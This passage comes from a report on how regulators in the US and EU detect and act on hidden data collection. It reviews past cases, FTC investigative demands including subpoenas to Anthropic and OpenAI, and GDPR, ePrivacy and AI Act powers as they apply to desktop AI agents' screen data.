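| Google (Safari) | 2011 | February 2012 | Outside researcher and a newspaper | Penalty approved, November 2012 |
| Vizio | February 2014 | November 2015 | Journalist, outside researchers and an investor filing | Settlement, February 2017 |
| Avast | 2014 | October 2019 | Outside researcher, then leaked documents | Settlement, February 2024 |
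| iPhone session replay | Not known | February 2019 | Outside researcher and a journalist | Apple's demand, one day later |
| *Rodriguez v. Google* | July 2016, as the case defines it | July 2020, when users sued | Internal documents disclosed in court | Verdict, September 2025 |

Regulators typically acted after someone else had published the evidence, then used their legal powers to establish details such as how Compete's filters worked. No agency's own laboratory appears to have made the discovery in any of these cases. In the Compete, DesignerWare, Avast and *Rodriguez* cases, collection went on for at least three years before it came to light. An official result then took from nine months, for the Safari cookies, to more than five years.

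The true delays are probably longer, because the table includes only collection that somebody found. Publishing a finding also doesn't guarantee a case. In January 2010 Edelman also showed that Google's browser toolbar kept reporting the pages people visited after they had clicked to disable it, but the FTC doesn't seem to have brought an action specifically over that behaviour.

Evidence from the user's machine was enough to start most of these cases, but it couldn't show what happened inside the company. Palant's traffic analysis couldn't identify Jumpshot's customers, and the users in *Rodriguez* needed internal documents to show what Google's staff knew. A leak revealed the customers in Avast's case, but without a leak, someone has to compel the company to disclose its records.

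### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's main tool for investigating hidden data collection is the civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena. It can require a company to produce documents, answer written questions and testify under oath. The FTC can issue one before it has evidence of a violation. A company can ask the agency to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

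For a desktop agent, the FTC could demand records of how long servers keep screenshots, who has looked at them and which datasets they were added to. But a demand gets investigators what the company has written down and what its staff remember. It doesn't let them search the servers unannounced, and the FTC normally keeps what it receives confidential unless it brings a case.

The agency is now using this power against two vendors of desktop agents, Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson told CBS News in early October 2026 that it had opened an investigation into these and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Curi (2026) first reported the subpoenas on 15 October in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, followed by CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

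The FTC sent the demands on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises Curi's article. The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and details of the companies' privacy policies. This information comes from one unnamed person familiar with the investigation, who also said that the FTC planned to send demands to other organisations and question executives. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

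The request for both marketing materials and privacy policies fits a deception case, in which the FTC would compare a company's claims with its practice. It is unclear whether the FTC will examine screen data, because the investigation grew out of safety incidents and no published account of the demands mentions screenshots, keystrokes or the data that desktop agents collect. By early December the FTC had not announced a complaint against either company.

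In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published a 20-page FTC demand that asked OpenAI about its training data, its handling of personal information and a bug that had exposed some users' chats. No public case resulted. Silence after an investigation doesn't show that the agency checked a particular promise and found it true.

### Inspection under European data protection law

European data protection authorities have broader inspection powers. Under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an authority can audit a company, order it to provide information, and access all the personal data the authority needs for its work. It can also enter premises and examine the equipment that processes data, subject to national procedural rules. If it finds a violation, it can order the company to delete data or stop processing it. For the most serious violations, it can fine the company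 up to 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

In principle, an authority could check a promise about data retention by examining the vendor's storage, logs and training records. It would face the same practical problems as any other auditor, but a company that obstructs it or gives false answers risks a further penalty, which is rarely true of a voluntary audit.

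The GDPR also gives users a right to request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within one month. If the copy includes old screenshots that the vendor promised to delete, the user can see that the promise was broken. Their absence proves little because the reply is the vendor's own statement, though the vendor would be breaking the law if it knowingly left them out.

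Cross-border cases tend to be slow because one authority usually leads them, the one in the country where the company has its main European establishment. OpenAI and Anthropic both serve European consumers through Irish companies, so complaints about their agents would normally go to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In April 2025, the commission opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train the AI model Grok.

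A second European law, the ePrivacy Directive, may offer a quicker route. It requires consent before a company stores information on a user's device or reads information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. Reading a file to complete a task would usually qualify. Uploading the rest of the project, as Grok Build did, would be hard to justify as necessary. National authorities can enforce this rule without waiting for Ireland's regulator, and France's CNIL has used it to fine Google and Amazon over cookies.

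### What the EU AI Act adds

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind that desktop agents run on. It can demand documents from a model's developer. It can also evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer is following the rules, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk at European level. To do so, it can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

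These powers concern the model, but the client controls when to take a screenshot and where to send it. An evaluator with complete access to a model's weights would learn nothing about a second upload channel like Grok Build's. The Commission's AI Office can also supervise an application if the same company makes both it and its model, as with the ChatGPT and Claude apps. But the Act sets no general limit on how much of a screen such an app may collect or how long the vendor may keep it. It leaves those questions to data protection law, which it expressly doesn't replace.

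The Act's rules on training data are the part most relevant to a desktop agent's privacy promises. A developer has to publish a summary of the content it used to train a model. In the Commission's template for that summary, the developer has to state whether it used data from people's interactions with the model or with its other products. A vendor that had promised not to train on screen data would therefore have to make a related statement to a regulator that can demand supporting documents. The summary is too general to cover a single feature, such as Computer History, and existing models have until August 2027 to comply.

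### No known action on a desktop agent's screen data

No regulator appears to have announced an enforcement action over the screen or keystroke data that a desktop agent collects. The public response to the Grok Build and ZCode uploads, which contained files rather than screen recordings, came from researchers, customers and journalists.

Regulators have examined related products. In May 2024, before Microsoft released Windows Recall, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said it was asking the company about the feature's safeguards. The ICO took no public enforcement action. The earlier French and Dutch cases over Windows 10 concerned telemetry about apps and usage, not screenshots.

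In December 2024 the CNIL fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring its staff too closely, partly with software that took regular screenshots of their computers. The CNIL, which had inspected the company after receiving complaints, objected that the screenshots could capture private emails, conversations and passwords. A desktop agent's screenshots can contain these too. But a vendor could argue that its users chose the software and that the agent needs the screenshots it takes during a task to do what they asked, neither of which was true for the company's staff. Those arguments would be weaker for a recorder that runs between tasks, and weaker still if an employer had installed the agent.
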